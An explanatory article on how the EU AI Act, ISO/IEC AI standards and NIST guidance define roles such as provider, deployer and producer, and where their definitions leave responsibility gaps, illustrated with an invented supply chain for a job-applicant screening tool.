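# How AI standards and laws assign responsibility to developers, providers, deployers and users, and where they leave gaps

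## Why an AI law needs roles, and how a duty can reach nobody

Laws and technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) assign responsibility by role. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines "provider" and "deployer" and sets duties for each, so a company has to work out which definition it meets to know its duties. Standards bodies and US state legislatures also define roles, but they sometimes use different terms or define the same terms differently. A set of defined roles is called a role taxonomy.

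Lawmakers assign duties to roles because few AI products have a single maker. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model developers and searched public documents for links between organisations. It found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, including chip makers, data-labelling firms, cloud companies and sellers of finished applications. The search missed private deals. No legislature could list so many firms by name, and many of them do several jobs. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Under the EU Act, a company that acts in more than one role owes the duties of all of them (*Recital 83*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

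Roles also establish who must do what before anything goes wrong, which is hard to work out afterwards. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the older idea of the "problem of many hands" to machine learning: when many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of a harm is often far removed from the decision that led to it. Roles solve this only if their definitions fit the way companies really work together. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank, criticised the draft EU Act because it assumed a linear chain ending in one accountable company, while CEPS researchers could describe seven different arrangements.

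Even people with no stake in the answer find the roles hard to apply. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had to identify who provided and who deployed the AI system in each of 9,001 recorded incidents. They could not rely on the labels in existing databases, one of which lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its "deployers" alongside Meta. They used the EU definitions instead and had two AI models label a sample of the incidents independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two models scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) called the line between developer and deployer a "billion-dollar question" because the two roles carry different obligations and different exposure to lawsuits.

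### One supply chain, from model to job applicant

An invented but ordinary case makes the definitions easier to test.

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lab | Trains a general-purpose model with 4×10^25 operations, outside the EU and the US, and publishes the weights |
| Host | Stores the model files online for anyone to download |
| Tuner | Trains the Lab's model further, with 10^22 operations, and passes on the result |
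| Vendor | Builds a product for screening job applicants on the Tuner's version and sells it |
| Employer | Uses the product in its offices in Ireland and Colorado |
| Applicant | Applies for a job with the Employer; the product wrongly rejects the application |

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and regulators use the total number of operations in training as a rough proxy for what a model can do. The Tuner's training run uses one four-thousandth as many operations as the Lab's, but even a small run can change how a model ranks people.

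*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an academic article on how the Act divides its duties, sorts the parties into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. These match the Lab, the Tuner, the Vendor and the Employer, but none matches the Host.

Real hiring products are usually more complicated than this. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, count over 250 commercial AI tools for personnel work. An employer may combine one company's résumé parser with another's ranking algorithm and set its own cut-off score. A parser that shows no bias by itself can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. So the Applicant may have been wronged even if no single component was faulty.

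### Standards, guidance, regulation and civil liability

The consequences of ignoring a role depend on the kind of text that sets it out. A voluntary standard, such as the international AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, binds only those who adopt it or agree by contract to follow it. Guidance is advice from a public body. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, publishes guidance on managing AI risks that companies may disregard without penalty.

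European guidance is closer to law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models says that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that reads the Act differently must be ready to defend its reading in court.

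Regulation, in the broad sense, means binding rules that an authority can enforce with fines or orders. The EU Act and Colorado's statute on automated decisions are both examples. Most regulatory duties apply whether or not anyone has been harmed.

Under civil liability, a victim can sue after harm occurs, and a court may order compensation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, to the makers of defective software and components. The paper also treats California's pending case against OpenAI as a test of whether courts can apply existing laws, written with human conduct in mind, to breaches by AI models and agents. A company may meet every regulatory duty and still lose a lawsuit, or break a rule and owe the victim no compensation.

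Standards can acquire legal weight too. European standards organisations write "harmonised standards" for the EU Act, and a company that follows a published one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Following a code of practice creates no such presumption. Because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main duties for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Vendor's and the Employer's heaviest EU duties have therefore been enacted but do not yet apply, while the Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model providers, such as the Lab, since August 2026.

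### Four kinds of gap

A responsibility gap, in the legal sense, is a harm or task for which no role-holder has a duty that it can perform and that an authority can enforce. This can happen in four ways, all of which occur in the example.

An **unassigned duty** is one attached to a role that nobody in the chain fills. For example, a model provider would have to document the Tuner's changes, but nobody owes that documentation because the Tuner's run is too small to make it an EU provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The Tuner would need over 1,300 times as much compute as it used to pass that threshold. The Host is in a similar position because it stores a bare model, while an "importer" or a "distributor" handles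 an AI system, according to the Commission's text of *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions.

Contracts may fill part of this gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. When that rule takes effect for recruitment tools, the Vendor will have a basis for asking the Tuner what it changed.

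An **unperformable duty** falls on someone who lacks the information or the control to carry it out. For example, the Employer must watch the product's results for bias, but it cannot inspect the Vendor's ranking method, the Tuner's data or the Lab's training. Sharma and Molamohammadi found that employers often get high-level summaries from vendors instead of detailed documentation, although the employers carry the legal liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the user at the end of a chain may not know of its risks. Two of them are that suppliers withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that some suppliers do not realise they have created a risk. A duty to disclose would help where suppliers withhold information, but it would do little about risks they have not recognised.

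New York City's Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer. Employers must commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish summaries, while vendors have no duties and can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Only about 5% of employers posted the required reports, but that figure doesn't show how many were unable to comply, how many were unwilling, and how many decided that the law did not cover their tool. The audits are better evidence of inability. An analysis of 116 of them found missing demographic data and opaque methods, as one would expect if the auditors could not see inside the tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if every party cooperated, though they base this on a review of literature and legal texts and did not test it on a working product.

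With a **doubly assigned duty**, two parties hold the same duty and each relies on the other to carry it out. For example, the Vendor and the Employer must both monitor the product in use, but each assumes that the other is looking for bias. The Vendor has tested its product in general but does not see the Employer's applicants, while the Employer sees them but trusts the Vendor's tests. Both may believe that they comply. Two parties can hold the same duty without leaving a gap if each can fulfil it separately. The EU Act requires both providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, and each answers for its own people. The problem arises when both are responsible for a single task that neither can complete alone.

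An **unenforceable duty** has a clear holder whom the authorities cannot reach. The Lab owes duties under the EU Act, but if it ignores them, regulators may find no office to inspect and no assets to seize. The Act requires foreign model providers to appoint a representative in the Union. Some open-source developers are exempt, but the Lab is not, because its model is above 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. However, if the Lab is willing to ignore its other duties, it can ignore this one too. Oxford Law Blogs points to enforcement against local deployers as a fallback. In the example, this can make the duty unperformable, because the local deployer is the Employer, who knows least about how the Lab trained its model.

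### The philosophers' "responsibility gap"

In philosophy, the phrase has an older and different meaning. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applied it to harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for, because nobody had enough control over the machine. The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual specifies, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is.

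A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what the elevator had learned to do. The manufacturer might even prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors before its performance reaches that level.

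Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. AI regulation needs to separate them, because law can impose a duty or a debt where there is no blame. A legislature that accepted everything Matthias wrote about the elevator could still require its manufacturer to carry insurance. A party can also be to blame without having the legal role that carries a duty. Suppose the Tuner had knowingly trained the model to mark down older applicants. Most people would blame it, and other laws might well apply, but it would still not be a provider of a general-purpose model under EU law.

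The two ideas are most alike when a duty cannot be performed, because someone must then answer for what they cannot control. Even then, the causes differ. The Applicant's rejection does not depend on a machine that keeps learning in use, since the Vendor can sell a product whose weights never change after the sale. The Employer has difficulty mostly because other companies hold the information, and a contract or statute can change that at least in part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in other fields, where software suppliers have pushed risk management onto end-users who lacked practical control.

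### Clash, oversight or choice

The remedy for a gap depends on its cause, so the evidence has to show whether each gap results from conflicting definitions, arises within a single law or is an exemption that legislators intended.

A company that operates in both Ireland and Colorado might expect their AI laws to conflict. The number of such laws is growing. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. These cover topics from deepfakes to rogue AI, so the total overstates how many define a developer or a deployer. Sharma and Molamohammadi treat the EU's "provider" and the American "developer" as two names for whoever creates and supplies a tool. Checking whether both terms apply to the same company requires reading the laws themselves.

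Other gaps come from the EU Act itself, rather than from differences between its definitions and Colorado's. CERRE (2025), another Brussels think tank, noted that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duties after release comparable to those for the most capable models. These providers and the companies that build on their models also don't have to tell each other about serious incidents.

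Legislators clearly left some of the other gaps on purpose. The European Commission's text of *Recital 89* exempts those who publish open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from duties towards the companies that use them. The 2026 amendments let deployers of high-risk systems, such as the Employer, process sensitive personal data to look for bias, but specify that this creates no obligation to look. Calling such a provision a gap is a criticism of the policy, and its defenders might reply that open-source developers would otherwise stop publishing, or that small firms could not bear the cost.

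A reader can separate the clashes from the rest by reading each law alone. It is harder to tell whether an omission was an oversight or a choice, because legislators do not always record their reasons. For example, CERRE could say only that the lack of a duty to share incident reports "may reflect an intention" to lighten the burden and to leave the duty with whoever has the better information.

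## Roles in ISO/IEC standards and in NIST guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a vocabulary for AI, *Information technology* (2022), usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 22989. It came out two years before the EU Act entered into force, and later ISO/IEC standards use the roles it defines.

The vocabulary gives people who write standards and contracts a common set of terms. It describes roles in only about three of its 60 pages, in the part that explains concepts and outside the numbered list of formal definitions. Those pages leave borderline cases open, such as how much a company must change someone else's model before it counts as the maker of a new one.

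### The six roles of ISO/IEC 22989

| ISO role | Sub-roles | Who this is |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Platform provider; product or service provider | Supplies products or services that use AI, or a platform on which others build them |
| AI producer | Developer | Designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI |
| AI customer | User | Uses an AI product or service, or passes it on to users |
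| AI partner | System integrator; data provider; evaluator; auditor | Does supporting work for producers and providers |
| AI subject | Data subject; other subjects | Someone whose data the system processes or whom its output affects |
| Relevant authorities | Policy makers; regulators | Set the rules or enforce them |

The main division is between the ISO producer, which makes AI, and the ISO provider, which supplies it. Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available* points out that one organisation can do both. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide by a firm that certifies companies against ISO standards, gives the example of a software company that uses OpenAI's models. The company is an ISO customer of OpenAI, and it becomes an ISO provider as well once it builds those models into a service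 for its own clients.

Under the ISO definition, a reseller of someone else's AI product counts as a provider even if it doesn't put its own name on the product, whereas an EU provider must supply the system under its own name or trademark. Both meanings are official in Europe. The European standards organisation CEN approved the ISO vocabulary without modification in June 2023, and the standards bodies of 34 countries had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Its adoption did not change anyone's legal position. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition, carries the standard warning that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

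"User" has two meanings in ISO/IEC publications. In the vocabulary, an ISO user uses an AI product or service. An older ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, defines an AI user as any individual or group that interacts with a system. A job applicant who answers a screening chatbot's questions is therefore a user under the older report, but would more naturally be an ISO subject in the vocabulary. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which organises the terms that companies need for compliance work, takes "AI user" from the report on trustworthiness, "AI developer" from the vocabulary and "AI provider" from the EU Act.

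### Where "developer" and "deployer" belong

Commercial guides to these roles disagree. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, treats "AI producer" and "AI developer" as the same role, and Schellman also describes producers as developers. Bastion's *AI Roles in ISO 42001* lists "developing AI models for customers" as a provider activity. It also says that ISO/IEC 42001 introduced the producer role, which was already in the earlier 2022 vocabulary.

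An ISO developer is one kind of ISO producer, because the vocabulary describes the developer in clause 5.19.3.2, a subclause of the producer's clause, 5.19.3.

The distinction between producer and developer matters when one company pays another to build an AI system. ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications (also published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications*, 2024), describes the developer as working for the producer, as an employee, contractor or partner. The producer also decides when to start and retire a system. If a bank hires a contractor to train a credit model, the bank is the ISO producer and the contractor is the ISO developer. Anyone who treats the two terms as synonyms could hold the contractor responsible for keeping an outdated model running, even though that decision belongs to the bank.

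None of the six main roles is called "deployer". The vocabulary uses only the verb, in its description of the producer, who "deploys" products or services. The noun appears in a note in ISO/IEC 42001, whose text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The note lists "AI deployers" among the kinds of AI producer. An ISO deployer is therefore on the supply side and puts a system into operation, while an EU deployer is the organisation that uses it.

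Some researchers use "deployer" for both roles. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, drew its definitions from US and Australian government standards and refined them through pilot testing. Under its definition, a deployer may build AI into products for customers or use it inside its own organisation, so both the Vendor and the Employer in the hiring example are deployers. If their contract said only that "the deployer" must watch for bias, each could cite a credible definition under which the other was responsible.

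### When each role is active

ISO/IEC 5339 keeps most of the roles in the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary and specifies when each is active. Developers and data providers work on design and testing before release. The "AI application provider", which corresponds to the vocabulary's product or service provider, mainly works on deployment and may also take part in operation and monitoring. Users also become involved at deployment. Only producers and customers are active at every stage.

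The timetable includes customers from the start because they create the demand, and producers often consult them about what a system should do. This fits a company that commissions its own system, but an employer that buys a finished hiring tool had no part in its design and may never see the test results. A contract that assigned duties by the timetable could give such a customer duties it cannot perform.

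ISO/IEC 5339 groups the people whom a system affects as the "community", which includes consumers, neighbours and work colleagues. It places them, together with regulators, at deployment and afterwards, when the producer has already made most of the choices that affect them. Under the standard, providers and others at earlier stages should identify the relevant risks and regulation, but this does not give the community a part in the design.

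ISO/IEC 5339 presents its advice as questions for people in each role to ask themselves. This format suits a company planning a product, but it gives a customer or a court little to enforce.

### Generative AI and the missing modifier

ISO/IEC is updating its AI vocabulary, which it wrote before ChatGPT came out. It put a draft amendment on generative AI to a vote between August and November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". It defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks.

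The draft does not add a role for whoever does the adapting. It changes clause 5.18 and adds clauses 5.20 to 5.24, but leaves clause 5.19, which contains the roles, as it was in 2022. The Tuner in the hiring example can call itself an ISO developer, but so can the Lab, and the vocabulary does not define where one's responsibility ends and the other's begins.

This may still change. The entry for the European version of the amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives a planned publication date of 17 March 2027. Work began in October 2025 on another amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, whose subject is not clear from its title.

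### Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company determines its own role

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to control its work with AI. An outside firm can certify that a company meets these requirements. Roles have more practical effect here than in the vocabulary, because a company's role helps determine which requirements matter to it.

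The process has four main steps:

1. The company considers the intended purpose of the AI systems that it develops, provides or uses, and determines its roles with respect to them.
2. It sets the boundaries of its management system and documents them.
3. It assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and compares its choice with a reference list of 38 controls in Annex A of the standard.
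4. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding controls.

A company that only uses purchased AI might exclude the controls on preparing training data and keep those on responsible use, but a company that trains models for sale would find it hard to justify excluding the training data controls.

A company must take the first step to conform, but it doesn't have to use the listed roles. A note gives the six ISO roles as examples, saying that a company's roles "can include, but are not limited to" them. According to another note, legal requirements may inform the company's choice. A company could therefore describe itself as an "EU deployer" in its documents and still conform.

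Companies also choose how much of their business the management system covers. If only one division runs it, "the organization" in the standard means that division. Schellman reports that companies usually build their certifications around the services they sell, since customers are usually the ones asking for a certificate. It advises a company that is both a customer and a provider in ISO's terms to focus on its role as a provider, because the controls on suppliers will cover its dealings as a customer. This makes commercial sense, but it can leave out internal tools. A software company might hold a certificate for its main product while nobody has examined the AI it uses to screen job applicants.

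### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can confirm that a company has determined its role, documented the scope of its management system, assessed its risks and given reasons for the controls it left out. The auditor can also challenge a role that does not fit the facts. If a company claims only the ISO role of customer but has records of training its own models, it has not properly determined its role.

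However, the auditor cannot conclude that the company has identified its legal role correctly. Whether it is an EU provider depends on the Act, and a regulator may disagree with a description of the company's role that satisfied the auditor.

Conformity also does not show that a product is accurate or fair. The standard requires companies to define how they will test a system and what results they will accept, but it does not set minimum results. Two companies with valid certificates could produce hiring tools with very different error rates. A certificate is evidence that a company has considered errors and has a process for dealing with them. This has some value, since a company without any process is less likely to notice a problem.

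The auditor can say least about how companies divide work between them. Control A.10.2 is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 that deals most directly with responsibility gaps. It requires a company that adopts it to ensure that responsibilities are allocated between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. But it is one of the 38 reference controls, so a company can leave it out if it gives a reason. Even a company that adopts it can only show its own side of the arrangement. The Vendor's documents might assign the Employer the job of checking results by age group, while the Employer's documents assign it to the Vendor. If the two companies have different auditors, neither auditor may notice the contradiction.

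Schellman's guide describes a "shared responsibility model" for producers and providers, like the one in cloud computing, but then makes producers accountable for both the components and the use of the finished system, presumably by mistake. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no default division of responsibility. A customer who wants to rely on a supplier's certificate should therefore ask for the documented scope, the statement of applicability and the contract terms that allocate the work.

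### NIST's ten tasks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 100-1, 2023) covers "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system. Appendix A sorts their work into ten kinds of task. The right-hand column below lists the kinds of AI producer in ISO/IEC 42001.

| NIST task | What the people do | ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| AI design | Set the system's objectives; collect and clean data | AI designers |
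| AI development | Build, train and test models | AI developers |
| AI deployment | Pilot the system; check that it works with older systems and complies with the rules | AI deployers |
| Operation and monitoring | Run the system and regularly assess its output and effects | AI operators |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Examine the system and find and fix problems | AI testers and evaluators |
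| Human factors | Study how people will use the system and adapt the design to them | AI human factor professionals |
| Domain expertise | Contribute knowledge of the field, such as medicine or recruitment | Domain experts |
| AI impact assessment | Examine effects such as bias and questions of safety and liability | AI impact assessors |
| Procurement | Buy models, products or services from other companies | Procurers |
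| Governance and oversight | Exercise management and legal authority over the organisation | AI governance and oversight professionals |

The lists contain the same items, and the last five are in the same order. ISO/IEC 42001 came out eleven months after NIST's framework and cites it in the same note, so its drafters very probably took the list from NIST. This would explain why an ISO standard includes "deployer" even though the vocabulary has no such role.

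The ISO/IEC 42001 note changes the meaning of NIST's ten task categories by placing them all under "AI producer". In NIST's framework, procurement tasks belong to whoever buys AI, often a company that has never built any. Read literally, the note makes the Employer's purchasing department an ISO producer of the tool it is buying. The ISO/IEC vocabulary is the better guide on this point because it has a separate role for customers.

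NIST also describes several groups outside the ten tasks. "Third-party entities" supply data, models or services to another organisation. NIST warns that their technology may be opaque and that they may accept more risk than the organisation that uses it. NIST has separate entries for end users and for the people a system affects, and notes that affected people may never interact with the system. The framework includes the Applicant but gives nobody a duty towards them.

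### Generative AI and misuse in NIST's later documents

NIST applied the framework to generative AI in its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024). The profile describes twelve risks, including false but confident output and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. Under each group of actions, NIST lists the related tasks, such as AI deployment or governance and oversight.

The profile cautions that an action meant for developers may not be relevant to deployers, but it doesn't give each of them a separate list. Each organisation decides which actions apply to it. This is convenient for a company that both adapts a model and sells a product, since it can take actions from anywhere in the profile. A company that wants to know what it may expect of its supplier gets less help, although the profile does recommend contracts that cover matters such as quality standards and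 security.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) comes closer to naming a responsible organisation. It covers powerful general-purpose models that someone could use to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. NIST's first public draft, in July 2024, focused on the companies that develop these models. It recommended that they anticipate and plan for misuse, protect the model from theft, and measure the risk and address it before release. They should also respond to misuse after release and tell others what they have done.

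The guidance concentrates on developers because only they can test the model for dangerous abilities and keep its weights secure before release. After release, other companies may know more about how people use it. The second draft, in January 2025, gave more attention to the rest of the supply chain and to developers of open models.

NIST published the framework in January 2023 and the profile in July 2024 as finished documents, but it put AI 800-1 out for comment as a draft twice. The second consultation closed in March 2025, and a company that cites either draft is relying on text that NIST expected to revise. The profile and the AI 800-1 drafts grew out of an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, though the revocation did not itself withdraw them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and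 diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, but it did not ask NIST to replace tasks with legal roles.

### Tasks or organisations

NIST's approach fits the way teams work. When an employer installs a hiring tool, the supplier's engineers may connect it to the applicant database while the employer's own staff run a pilot and decide who will read the scores. NIST counts all of this as AI deployment. A definition that treated only one of the two companies as "the deployer" would leave out the other company's work.

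A list of tasks can also separate people within a company. NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. A role such as "provider" covers the whole company, so it cannot make this distinction. Tools for responsible AI also have specific users. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a review that sorts these tools by actor and stage, defines developers as the people who prepare data and train models, such as data engineers, and puts senior executives in a separate group of leaders. A data engineer can use a toolkit for detecting bias, but a board of directors needs a different kind of tool.

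A list of tasks also helps with cases that are hard to fit into legal definitions. Someone has to test a model whether its maker sells it, gives it away or keeps it for internal use, so the list applies even without a sale. It also works for all seven supply arrangements that CEPS researchers described.

NIST's framework states that everyone involved shares responsibility for making a system trustworthy and fit for its purpose, but it makes nobody in particular answerable for a given task. This need not cause trouble within one company, because the framework asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and asks organisations to document who does what, so an employee who finds a problem should know where to take it. Two companies, however, have no executive in common. If neither compares the scores of older and younger applicants, one can tell from the framework that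 the comparison is part of the work, but not which company was responsible for it.

NIST could fairly defend the framework's design by saying that it wrote the framework for organisations that want to manage their own risks and never set out to assign blame. But legislators have to know whom a regulator will fine or a victim will sue, so state laws that reward companies for following NIST's framework still have to define developers and deployers themselves.

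The ISO/IEC roles are only partly better in this respect. They describe organisations, so two companies can use them in a contract, but each company determines its own role and no authority corrects it. A company can combine the two approaches by using NIST's tasks to list the work and a contract to make one company responsible for each task. This would settle who compares the applicants' scores in the hiring example. It would not help with the Lab and the Tuner, who published their work for anyone to download and may have no contract with the companies that use it.

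## Providers and deployers of AI systems in the EU AI Act, and how one becomes the other

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company determine its own role. But under the EU AI Act, whether a company is a provider or a deployer depends on what it does with an AI system, and a regulator can disregard the label in its contracts or policies. The role can also change after the sale. For example, an employer that buys a hiring tool starts as its deployer but can become its provider by altering it.

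### The Act's six operators

The Act's collective term for companies and people with a role is "operator". Article 3 lists six kinds.

| Operator | Who this is | Main task for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark | Makes the system comply |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | Uses the system as instructed and supervises it |
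| Importer | Based in the EU; brings to the EU market a system that carries a foreign company's name | Checks the provider's assessment and paperwork before sale |
| Distributor | Any other company in the chain that makes the system available in the EU | Checks the markings and accompanying documents |
| Authorised representative | Based in the EU; accepts a provider's written mandate to act for it | Keeps the documents and answers the authorities |
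| Product manufacturer | Makes a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that contains an AI system | Becomes the provider if it supplies the AI under its own name as a safety component |

A provider under the EU AI Act does not have to write any code. If a bank pays a contractor to train a credit model and then uses the model under the bank's name, the bank is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A company can also be the provider of a system it gives away for free.

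Most of the duties on operators apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasons, and an authority can overrule it.

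### From "user" to "deployer"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal called the deployer a "user" and defined the role in almost the same words as the final Act does. The European Parliament changed "user" to "deployer" in its negotiating position of June 2023, and the final Act kept the change.

The Act does not explain why "deployer" replaced the proposal's "user", but "user" was as ambiguous here as in ISO/IEC publications. With a screening chatbot, "user" could suggest the applicant who answers the questions, but in the proposal it referred to the employer, who decides to run the chatbot and whose staff act on the results. Recital 13 of the final Act makes the distinction explicit by noting that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

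The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. An applicant who asks a chatbot to improve a CV has no duties under the Act. Neither does someone who makes a fake video of a neighbour for private amusement, because the duty to label deepfakes falls on deployers. The 2026 ban on using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent also falls on deployers. Other laws may still apply to private users, and the company that supplied the software keeps its duties as a provider. The exception depends on the activity, so a self-employed recruiter who ranks candidates with a chatbot on a home computer is a deployer.

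### What each must do

Article 16 lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, mostly by reference to other articles. Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of these systems in a single, shorter text.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, document it, assess its conformity and register it | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it |
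| Instructions | Write them | Follow them |
| Data | Ensure the quality of training, validation and test data | Ensure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data |
| Logs | Design the system to record events; keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Watch the system on the basis of the instructions; suspend use if it presents a risk |
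| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities and investigate | Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
| People affected | Design the system so that humans can oversee it | Tell workers before using it at work; tell people when it helps make decisions about them |

The provider has heavier duties because the Act follows EU product safety law, in which the manufacturer is responsible for the design. The provider also shapes the deployer's duties, because a deployer monitors a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the Vendor's instructions for its hiring tool never mention comparing scores by age group, the Employer can argue that nobody told it to make that comparison.

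For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. The quality of the assessment matters later too, because the assessment is the baseline for deciding whether someone has changed the system enough to become its new provider.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended much of the Act but left Articles 16 and 26 and the definitions of provider and deployer unchanged. Its most important changes for roles are in Article 25.

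### Three events that create a new provider

Under Article 25(1), any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

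The first event occurs, for example, when a consultancy sells the Vendor's hiring tool under its own brand. Article 25 allows the two companies to allocate the obligations differently by contract, but it does not specify whether such a contract limits which company a regulator can pursue. The article includes no similar allowance for the other two events.

The third event can occur without any technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a study for CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system, gives it a job description and a batch of CVs with a standard prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has become the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool, even though it has not altered the chat system.

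Under a separate rule, product manufacturers can count as providers. If a high-risk system is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, the manufacturer counts as the system's provider when the system goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name, or goes into service under that name after the product's sale. This rule no longer covers machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved to its own sectoral law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

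A new provider takes on every duty in Article 16, including technical documentation for a system that another company designed. Without that company's help, the new provider could not perform many of these duties.

### What the first provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), when one of the three events occurs, the first provider is no longer considered the provider, but only of "that specific AI system". If one customer alters its copy of the Vendor's tool, the Vendor remains the provider of its other customers' copies.

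In return, the first provider must cooperate with the new one. This general duty was already in the 2024 text, which required "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access" without explaining either. The 2026 amendments specify that, where relevant, the first provider must:

- supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- tell the new provider about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails
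- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes*, that Parliament's negotiators wanted stronger duties along the supply chain and penalties for ignoring them. They largely succeeded, and a breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

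The duty is weaker for general-purpose systems. The maker of an ordinary chatbot has never had to assess it as a high-risk system, so the maker may not have the kind of documentation the new provider needs. The amended article requires the maker to make documentation available, but it is unclear whether this includes writing documentation that doesn't exist yet. The article also protects trade secrets and other confidential information, which gives a reluctant supplier another reason to withhold information.

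The first provider can avoid the duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. The Vendor cannot use it because its hiring tool was high-risk from the start.

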